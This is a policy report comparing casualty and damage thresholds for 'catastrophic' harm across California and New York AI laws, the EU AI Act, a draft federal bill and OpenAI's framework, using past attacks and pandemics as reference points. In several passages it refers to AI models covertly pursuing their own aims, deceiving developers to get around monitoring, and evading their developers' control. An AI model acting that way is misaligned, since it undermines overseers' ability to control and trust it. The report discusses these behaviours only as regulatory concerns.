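# How many deaths count as a catastrophe: severity thresholds in AI laws, developer frameworks and advocacy

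## What is a severity threshold, and what does it count?

Governments and companies that write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) usually aim the strictest ones at the worst outcomes, which they call "catastrophic", "severe" or "mass casualty" harm. Typical examples are a cyberattack on a power grid or an attack with a biological or chemical weapon that an AI model helped someone prepare. Depending on the text, these terms can mean anything from about fifty people killed or injured to human extinction, and some texts give no number. Campaigners for and against such rules use the same terms, often without saying how much harm they mean.

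A severity threshold is the size of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, at which a rule or policy begins to apply. Doctors, prosecutors, emergency planners and scholars of global risk were setting such thresholds before AI policymakers did. Their thresholds varied widely because they served different purposes.

### Severity, probability and capability

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, and probability is how likely it is. People often confuse the two, and "a serious risk" can mean either. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), a public list of the emergencies the country plans for, scores them separately. It describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, then rates that scenario from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. The top likelihood score means only a chance above 25%, over two years for malicious acts and over five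 for accidents and natural hazards. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood (a chance of 5–25%). A civil nuclear accident also gets 5 for impact, but a lower likelihood score.

Capability is what someone or something is able to do. In the British method, officials score the likelihood of a terrorist attack by weighing the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the targets. Better tools for attackers therefore make a given scenario more likely but no more severe, unless the tools are so much better that a worse scenario becomes plausible. An AI model could have either effect, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it can help with some step of weapons work.

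AI developers nonetheless base many of their rules on capability, because they can test it. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, or help someone do, that triggers safeguards, and it need not include a casualty figure. A company can test whether its model answers laboratory questions as well as a trained biologist without estimating how many people would die if the answers reached the wrong person. To estimate deaths from the test result, someone has to make assumptions about who would use the answers, what else that person would need, and how an attack would unfold.

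Safety engineers in other industries face the same problem. Car makers, for instance, grade a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how far a driver could control it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) used that scheme to examine Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They soon got stuck on severity because Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and they concluded that nobody can check a claim that a system will not cause an undefined harm. They therefore defined severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

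### The five elements of a threshold

A severity threshold has five elements: what it counts, how many, whether the harm must come from a single incident, how closely the AI must have contributed, and what crossing the threshold triggers. Barrett and colleagues' definition specifies the size of the harm and whether it must come from a single incident. Their surrounding argument covers the AI's contribution and what crossing the threshold triggers. Most disagreements about whether some harm "counts" are about one of these five elements, often one other than the number.

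Severity thresholds differ in what they count. A casualty usually means a person killed or injured, so "fifty casualties" and "fifty deaths" are different thresholds, and the gap between them can be enormous. British officials, however, count casualties separately from fatalities and include illness and mental health effects. Some rules count only serious injuries, which makes the threshold harder to meet. Financial loss is usually listed as an alternative, so an event can qualify without hurting anybody. A review of the Google DeepMind argument cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. That exceeds the review's $1 billion threshold with no deaths counted. The review also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a botched software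 release, as a case of severe harm, although that loss is below its own threshold.

The number is the most quoted part of a severity threshold, and AI laws and companies set it at different levels. The threshold also depends on which harms count and over what period, so 100 deaths in a single explosion is a different threshold from 100 injuries spread over a year.

That makes the words "single incident" important, but they are hard to apply. The anthrax letters of 2001 came in two mailings, postmarked September 18 and October 9, and *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* reports two distinct clusters of illness, with 13 days between them and a late case in Connecticut. Most people would call this one incident, because one campaign lay behind it. The same question about September 11 went to court, because the insurance on the World Trade Center paid out per occurrence.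 In 2004 two juries gave opposite answers for different insurers, depending on the wording of the policies. A single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up through many small incidents. If a thousand people died over a year because each had followed bad medical advice from the same chatbot, no single incident would come near a threshold of fifty. The UK Government leaves slow harms off its scale and assesses them by a separate method. It classes the general effects of AI as one of these "chronic" risks, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

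Contribution is the element with the least settled vocabulary. If the only test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, it can cover far too much. There would have been no anthrax letters without the US Postal Service, for example, yet nobody holds the Postal Service responsible for the deaths. A narrower test is uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do something compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. A chatbot that corrects the grammar of an attacker's notes has contributed to the attack in some thin sense but provided almost no uplift. Software can also do the damage directly, with no human attacker, as the CrowdStrike update did. A threshold written for one of these cases may fit the others badly.

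Thresholds also differ in what happens when they are crossed. A company may have to file a report, add safeguards, hold back a product or pay a penalty. Some thresholds apply to harm that has happened and others to harm that somebody foresees. For foreseen harm, someone must also decide how likely fifty deaths must be before the rule applies. A low number is easy to defend when the consequence is a report, and much harder to defend when it is a ban. Two texts with the same figure but different consequences are therefore different policies, and comparing only the figures will mislead.

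### A scale of past events

Six events show how widely death tolls vary. They include the best-known modern biological and chemical attacks, the deadliest terrorist attack on record, and two pandemics.

| Event | Deaths | Injured or ill | Spread from person to person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon salmonella poisonings, 1984 | 0 | 751 | Hardly |
| US anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | 17 survivors | No |
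| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 13, or 14 with a victim who died in 2020 | More than 5,000 sought care | No |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 2,977, besides the 19 hijackers | Thousands | No |
| COVID-19 | About 7 million reported worldwide; about 15 million excess deaths in 2020–21 alone | Hundreds of millions | Yes |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | Often put at 50 million; estimates run from 17 to 100 million | About 500 million infected | Yes |

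The Oregon case is the largest bioterrorist attack in US history by number of people made ill. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) recounts how members of a religious commune contaminated food at ten restaurants in The Dalles, a town of about 10,500, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. The attack made 751 people ill, equal to about one in fourteen of the town's residents. Several nearly died, but no one was killed. The paper also cites an estimate that biological attacks make up only 0.02% of recorded terrorist attacks, so any scale of past events rests on very few cases.

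In the Tokyo subway attack, the number of injuries is uncertain. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, and more than 5,000 people went to hospitals and clinics. Many had slight symptoms or none, and had come because they were frightened. The attack injured one thousand people or five thousand, depending on what counts as an injury, and any threshold that counts injuries has the same ambiguity.

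The anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five of them. Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal used US government audits and other records to estimate that testing 26 buildings and decontaminating seven of them cost $320 million, according to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today*. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide*, a study of fumigation, gives the same total for environmental remediation across the country. *Effect of inoculation method on the determination of decontamination efficacy* gives a lower figure of more than $290 million, but this covers only decontamination, so the estimates are compatible. Even the higher estimate excludes medical care and the criminal investigation. It comes to $64 million per death but is still well below $1 billion.

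A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, did not consider the 2001 anthrax attacks a catastrophe in terms of illness and death, but described their economic and social consequences as enormous. In one poll in late November 2001, a third of Americans were taking precautions with their mail. A threshold meant to cover events like this one would need to count something other than deaths.

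### Why contagion changes the kind of harm

COVID-19's death toll in the table is more than two thousand times that of September 11, even using its lower count, mainly because the two events caused deaths in different ways.

Chemical poisons, and bacteria such as anthrax that don't ordinarily spread between people, harm only the people exposed to the release. The death toll is roughly the number of people exposed multiplied by the share of them who die, so an attacker who wants to kill twice as many people has to expose twice as many. The toll can be terrible, but the size of the release and the number of people it can reach limit it.

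A disease that spreads can infect many more people than were exposed at the start. Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 cases. If R is 0.5, those 100 people infect 50, who infect 25, and the outbreak dies out after about 200 cases. If R is 2, the 100 infect 200, who infect 400, and the tenth round of transmission alone infects more than 100,000 people. In the simplest textbook model, where nobody is immune and nobody changes their behaviour, a disease with an R of 2 infects about 80% of the population before it dies out. That percentage is almost the same whether the outbreak began with ten cases or a thousand. The size of such an outbreak is limited by immunity, medicine and people's behaviour rather than by the size of the original release.

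An outbreak can keep growing only if R, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1, so small differences in how well a germ spreads can matter more than large differences in how deadly it is. British planners worry most about germs that travel by breath. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) notes that such diseases spread quickly through close contact and leave "few easy immediate countermeasures". The pandemic scenario in the 2026 guide assumes that up to half the population falls ill.

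In this report, a limited-casualty attack is one that harms only the people directly exposed, typically tens to low thousands. Pandemic-class harm comes from a disease that spreads between people and could kill millions. The phrase "biological weapon" covers both, which is a large part of why people shift from one to the other when they argue. To cause pandemic-class harm, a contagious disease must also spread faster than health authorities can contain it. SARS spread between people, but the 2003 outbreak killed fewer than 800 because health authorities found and isolated cases in time.

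### What the words meant before AI policy used them

In emergency medicine, a mass casualty incident has no fixed size. The World Health Organization described it in 2007 as an event that produces more patients at one time than local resources can handle by routine procedures. A bus crash with fifteen badly injured passengers may qualify in a rural county with one small hospital but not in a large city. This definition suits emergency medicine because hospitals respond to the label by calling in staff and sending patients elsewhere. It works poorly in a law about AI models, which has no local hospital to measure against. US law does set a number for a related term. For the purposes of federal help to local police, it defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident.

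"Weapon of mass destruction" sounds as though it must involve a great many deaths. In American criminal law it does not. The definition in the U.S. Code (2012) has four branches:

- a "destructive device", a term that elsewhere in the code takes in bombs and grenades
- a weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals
- a weapon involving a biological agent, toxin or vector
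- a weapon designed to release dangerous levels of radiation

None of these contains a minimum number of victims. Under the U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction*, a person commits the offence by using such a weapon without lawful authority, or by threatening, attempting or conspiring to use one, so a plot that hurts nobody can qualify. Federal prosecutors brought this charge over the home-made bombs at the 2013 Boston Marathon, which killed three people. A death allows a heavier sentence but doesn't affect whether the weapon counts as a weapon of mass destruction. The statute defines these weapons by type, so anyone who takes the term in an AI policy to imply a scale of harm is adding a requirement that American criminal law doesn't have.

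The UK Government does use numbers. Its 2023 and 2025 registers give the same example bands:

| Impact score | Label | Fatalities | Casualties (counted separately) | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
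| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition's figures for a "moderate" cyberattack fit the same scale. They are up to 200 fatalities, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

The band a past event falls into depends heavily on which column is used. The Oregon poisonings fall below the lowest band for fatalities but in the fourth band for casualties. The anthrax letters score 1 for deaths and 3 for the cost of the clean-up. Their 17 surviving patients fall into two casualty bands because the bands overlap slightly as printed. Officials score seven kinds of impact, including disruption to essential services and damage to international relations, and combine the scores into one. In 2026 they raised the rating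 for a failure of the water supply to "catastrophic" after finding that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought, so a "catastrophic" rating does not always mean a particular number of deaths.

The upper limit of each fatality band is five times that of the band below, except for the top band, which has no upper limit. In the 2025 register, smaller chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks score 2, medium ones 3, and larger ones 5, the same as a pandemic. An attack that killed 1,100 people would get the same fatality score as a pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands. If the bands continued to multiply by five, the UK's death toll from COVID-19, more than 200,000, would fall in band 8. This hardly matters to a civil servant deciding what to prepare for, since everything in the top band deserves a plan, but it means the fatality score can't show how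 much deadlier one "catastrophic" harm is than another.

American emergency managers tend to describe a catastrophe by its characteristics. *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Stullken, Lauland and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, starts from the common understanding that catastrophic incidents have worse consequences than other disasters, cover more ground and last longer. Congress took a similar approach in its 2022 law on global catastrophic risk. In that part of the U.S. Code, one characteristic of a catastrophic incident is that it may quickly exceed what state and local authorities can supply, which is the hospital's test applied to a larger area. Global catastrophic risk is defined there as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale, and existential risk as the potential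 for human extinction, with no figure in either definition.

Scholars have been more willing to give numbers. In the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not count as a global catastrophe, and that one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would. They deliberately left the range in between vague. COVID-19 falls below 10 million deaths by the counts that countries reported, but above it by the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths. A 2016 report by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, also called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set a much higher threshold. To meet it, an event must kill about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people today, or do comparable damage. The 1918 influenza would fall short because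 it killed 50 million people out of roughly 1.8 billion, or less than 3%.

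## What casualty and damage figures do AI laws and bills use?

Most of the casualty figures in American AI bills come from two California bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. New York has since copied SB 53's figures, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has copied them in a draft bill for Congress. The European Union regulates the same kind of model without setting a number of deaths or a sum of money.

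| Text | People | Money | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| SB 53, as enacted (September 2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Published safety plans, incident reports |
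| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Government may block the model |
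| EU AI Act (2024) | No number | No number | Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports |

### SB 1047 and the figure of 500

SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations and over $100 million worth of computing power, and to some versions that developers made by training those models further. Its central rule was a ban. A developer could not release such a model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". In the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), critical harm comes in four kinds:

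- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and the result is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
- A model acting with limited human oversight does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it, and the result is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
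- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs that is comparably severe.

SB 1047 opens with definitions of fifteen terms, including "person" and "developer", but doesn't define "mass casualties". Its harm threshold includes a figure of $500 million for damage but no number of deaths or injuries. Some people mistakenly believe the threshold was 500 casualties, probably because of press shorthand. Fortune (2024), for example, described the bill as aimed at harm such as "mass casualties or property damage above $500 million", and readers can easily misread the number as applying to both. SB 53 may have added to the confusion because it also contains a figure of $500 million, which is the annual revenue above which its stricter duties apply to a company.

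The bill gave an exact figure for damage but did not say how many deaths counted as "mass casualties". From 2026, the state would have adjusted the $500 million threshold each year for inflation, to the nearest hundred dollars. A developer could not have told from the bill whether a dozen deaths qualified, and older uses of such phrases in hospitals and federal law would not have settled the question. The fourth kind of critical harm added to the uncertainty because its severity had to be comparable to a number of casualties that the bill did not specify. The first definition also did not count financial damage, so it would not have covered a radiological device that made a city centre unusable but hurt few people, even if the damage ran to billions of dollars. Prosecutors would have had to argue that the harm was "comparable".

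The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an earlier draft, from March 2024, that instead used the term "hazardous capability". A model had this capability if someone could use it to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without it. The definition was a capability threshold that included both a severity threshold and a test of uplift. Mass casualties appeared only in the clause on weapons. For cyberattacks and for crimes that a model committed autonomously, the sole measure was $500 million of damage, so a cyberattack that killed 200 hospital patients but caused $50 million of damage would have counted only under the clause on comparable threats.

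The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that by June the bill defined "critical harm" instead of "hazardous capability", and that its clauses on cyberattacks and autonomous crime now listed mass casualties as an alternative to $500 million in damage. The final text kept a weaker form of the earlier comparison with a world without the model, as an exception for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. Adding mass casualties to the two clauses meant that the bill covered cyberattacks that killed many people but caused less than $500 million in damage. It also made the lack of a definition of "mass casualties" more important, because the phrase now appeared in three clauses instead of one.

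Unlike the ban, the fines did not depend on mass casualties or large losses. The attorney general could seek a penalty if a developer's violation killed or injured even one person, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million. Brookings described a late amendment, which Anthropic had asked for, as letting the attorney general sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The final wording is broader, because the penalty clause refers to death or bodily harm to another human, with no minimum number, and the clause on court orders has no such condition.

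In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's threshold for which models it covered. The bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. His published reasons did not depend on how many casualties were too many, so Wiener had no guidance from the veto on that question when he tried again.

### Why SB 53 moved from 100 people to 50

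SB 53's first casualty threshold was higher than its final one. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a July 2025 hearing, the bill then defined "catastrophic risk" by the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The committee's September analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives a threshold of more than 50 people and the same damage figure.

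At a hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had told Wiener that she did not know where he got the figure of a hundred and that it seemed like a lot, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said that AI companies had to understand the consequences of large-scale safety events, and recalled, "We had to pick a number." When the newspaper asked Wiener's staff about the reasons for the September amendments, a spokesperson said they could not answer.

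Mebust's remark is the nearest thing to an explanation on the public record, but it explains only why the bill needed some number, not why 50 is better than 100 or 20. Perhaps the chair wanted a lower figure and Wiener halved it, but nobody involved has said so. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways in which the bill had become narrower to meet opponents' concerns, including lower fines and no independent audits. The new casualty figure isn't on the list, and it wouldn't fit there, because a lower number makes a law apply to more events.

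Other changes narrowed the same definition. The July version counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the version enacted in September counts only harm from a single incident. The July version also covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted version covers cyberattacks only where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a chatbot to help it shut down a hospital network and 120 patients died, the July version would have counted the deaths. The enacted version would not, because the gang was directing the attack, unless the model had also escaped someone's control. Looking only at the halved death threshold would therefore overstate how much stricter SB 53 became in September.

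### How New York arrived at the same figure

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it used the term "critical harm" and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. Unlike SB 1047, it specified a number of casualties. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, a critical harm occurs when a model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property or money.

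Amendments in 2026 replaced almost all of this with California's text. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), they replaced the old term with "catastrophic risk", lowered the threshold to more than 50 people, and required the harm to come from a single incident. The definition in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches SB 53's almost word for word. The amendments also removed the ban on risky releases. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

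California and New York both use "more than 50", but New York's adoption is not independent evidence that 50 is the right place for the threshold. The drafting history suggests that the figures match because New York took the whole definition from California, rather than because experts agree on the number. California's legislators have never published a reason for choosing it. Still, any figure in this range would be somewhat arbitrary, and a shared definition makes the two laws easier for companies to follow.

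### What the shared definition covers

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to property losses above $1 billion. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or certain crimes, such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

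The count combines deaths and serious injuries, and the total must exceed 50. An attack that killed three people and seriously injured 48 would meet the threshold, but one that killed exactly 50 and injured nobody would not. Summaries often misstate this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the September bill as dealing with "more than 50 deaths", though its account of the definition a page later includes injuries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the figure as "50 or more people". Being off by one is harmless, but leaving out injuries makes the threshold look much harder to meet than it is.

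Neither law defines "foreseeable and material risk" or attaches a probability to it. In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. A one-in-three chance of killing 60 people is surely material. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people might be too, and on average it would kill fifty times as many. The definition doesn't rank one above the other. It also doesn't set a probability below which a company may ignore a risk of 51 casualties. For most models, that will matter more than whether the casualty threshold is 50 or 100.

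A model can **"materially contribute"** to a harm without being the only or main cause. If a person builds a weapon with a model's help and uses it, the developer's release of the model can still have contributed materially. The laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself made no material contribution. They also exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose AI models that includes frontier models. This second exclusion is stricter on developers than SB 1047's, under which a company could have pointed to a smaller model, outside the bill's scope, that gave the same answer. SB 53 doesn't allow that defense if the smaller model is a foundation model.

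The exception's phrase "substantially similar form" will be hard to apply to the cases that worry people most. For example, every fact in a model's answer might appear in the scientific literature, but scattered over forty papers that only a specialist would know how to combine. In defending the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can put the information together and guide the user through the work. On that reading, the exception protects a model that repeats a textbook page but not one that guides the user in this way.

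The sentence is long enough that "arising from a single incident" could grammatically apply to the $1 billion alone. The committee read it as applying to the casualties as well, and so does Cooley. The laws do not define where one incident ends and the next begins, a question that the World Trade Center's insurers took to court. If a model helped one person make a single batch of poison, and that person released it in two cities a month apart, injuring 30 people each time, a lawyer could argue for one incident or two. SB 53's July wording would have made this case easy to decide, since two attacks under one plan are plainly a "scheme". SB 1047 also avoided the problem for computer attacks by counting a "series of cyberattacks".

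The definition excludes a model's help with an ordinary bombing or shooting, however many people die, if a human is in charge and the model is under control. It also excludes harm that accumulates slowly across many separate conversations. Neither state counts a fall in the value of shares as financial damage. Otherwise, the damage from a minor accident caused by a company's model might pass $1 billion merely because investors panicked.

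### What the two state laws require

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the figure of 50 mainly to decide what companies must write about, and neither law forbids releasing a model that could kill more than 50 people. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish, and follow, a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The company sets its own capability thresholds in the framework for deciding when a model could cause harm of the size set in the law. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

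The full text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a second and much lower threshold for reporting what has already gone wrong. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model and it causes death or bodily injury.
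- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Theft of the weights or loss of control must be reported if it causes even one death or injury, and the injury need not be serious. Such a low threshold makes sense for reporting, since the authorities may learn from an accident that hurts one person how a later one could hurt thousands. Deception must be reported even if nobody is hurt, but that provision refers to catastrophic risk, whose definition includes the figure of 50.

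The reporting duty is less clear for misuse. If a man kills four people with a chemical weapon by following a model's expert instructions, no one has stolen the model's weights and the developer has not lost control of it. The company must therefore report the deaths only if they are harm from a catastrophic risk that has "materialized". The statute could be read to mean that the risk materialized because the weapon might have killed hundreds, or that a catastrophic risk materializes only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured. Under the second reading, the official record would omit the failed or partial attacks from which regulators could learn most.

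California requires developers to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Both states require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, with no minimum number of people at risk. The July draft of California's SB 53 would also have required companies to report any unauthorised access to model weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. New York's original bill also covered incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had happened yet.

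The penalties depend little on the number of victims. A large developer in California faces up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from as much as $30 million in the original bill. California's statute has no fine for causing an event with 50 victims, though the San Francisco Public Press treated the $1 million as one and calculated $20,000 per life. Under SB 53, a company could owe $1 million for failing to report one injury, but would owe the state nothing if its model contributed to 500 deaths and it had published its framework, followed it and reported on time.

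Victims would have to rely on ordinary liability law, which both acts leave in place. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general recover damages as well as penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's original bill held a developer responsible for what others did with its model only if the harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is much harder to prove than a foreseeable and material risk. The amended act does not let private individuals sue under it, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was to blame.

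California also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a casualty figure, an engineer who believes a model could help someone poison 30 people has weaker protection under this part of the law than one who believes it could help poison 60. California's general whistleblower law may still cover the first engineer.

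### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no severity threshold in casualties or euros for the most capable models. It uses the term "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale. A model that helped spread a pandemic would fit, and so might one that undermined elections without injuring anyone. The California and New York definitions do not cover the election case.

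The EU's AI Act uses a threshold for training computation instead of a casualty figure. It presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. Regulators can add other models on grounds such as reach, and they may count 10,000 registered business users as a sign of wide reach. These numbers are much easier to check than a forecast of deaths, but they measure how large and widespread a model is. A developer still has to judge how much harm the model could do.

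The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to guide developers in making that judgment. Companies that sign it agree to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For weapons, they consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or significantly increases the impact those people could achieve. The code sets no minimum for that impact, and signatories define their own risk tiers, chiefly by what a model can do. California specifies how much harm companies should consider and lets them choose the capability tests, while companies in Europe have a say in both.

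The EU is more specific about harm that has already occurred. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whether or not anyone stole the model or lost control of it. In the chemical weapon example, the developer may or may not have to report the four deaths in California, but it would have to report them in the EU if its model led to them even indirectly. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. The short deadline for infrastructure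 suggests that the deadlines reflect how fast harm can spread as well as how severe it is.

### The same figure in a federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the federal government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would periodically examine the companies and their models. If the evaluators found such a risk, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to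 tell the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as California's SB 53, but for a different purpose. In SB 53, more than 50 casualties is the threshold at which a company must explain itself publicly, while in Anthropic's draft it is the threshold below which the government may not stop a model. A lower number in the draft would therefore give the government more power. Press coverage again shortened the wording. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gave it as "killing or injuring more than 50 people", without the word "seriously". Taken literally, that would let the government act against a model that might cause only minor injuries to 51 people.

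The word "imminent" matters more than the casualty number. SB 53's "material" risk has no time limit, while an imminent risk is usually one of harm that is about to happen. If evaluators found that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, the possible deaths would run to thousands, far above 50. But no one might know of a particular attacker, and an attacker who started on the day of release might need months. Government lawyers could argue that the danger becomes imminent once the model is public. The company's lawyers could answer that a capability is not an imminent attack. If the court agreed with the company, the model would go on sale, even if the threshold were five casualties instead of 50.

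Safety advocates attacked the draft for similar reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the proposals as sensible policies the company had advocated since June. The draft would also override some state AI laws, possibly including those from which it took its figures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite part of the bill. The part the company has identified as imprecise is the wording on state laws.

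## What does OpenAI mean by "severe harm", "High" and "Critical"?

California and New York tell developers how much harm to consider, but each company decides what a model must be able to do before safeguards apply. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, records its decisions in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The second version, from April 2025, appears to be the latest, although OpenAI has been working on a replacement since August 2026.

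OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Like California's SB 53, it counts deaths and injuries together. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for people and 200 times for money. The September 11 attacks would meet it, but the Tokyo sarin attack almost certainly would not, because many of those who sought care were not badly hurt.

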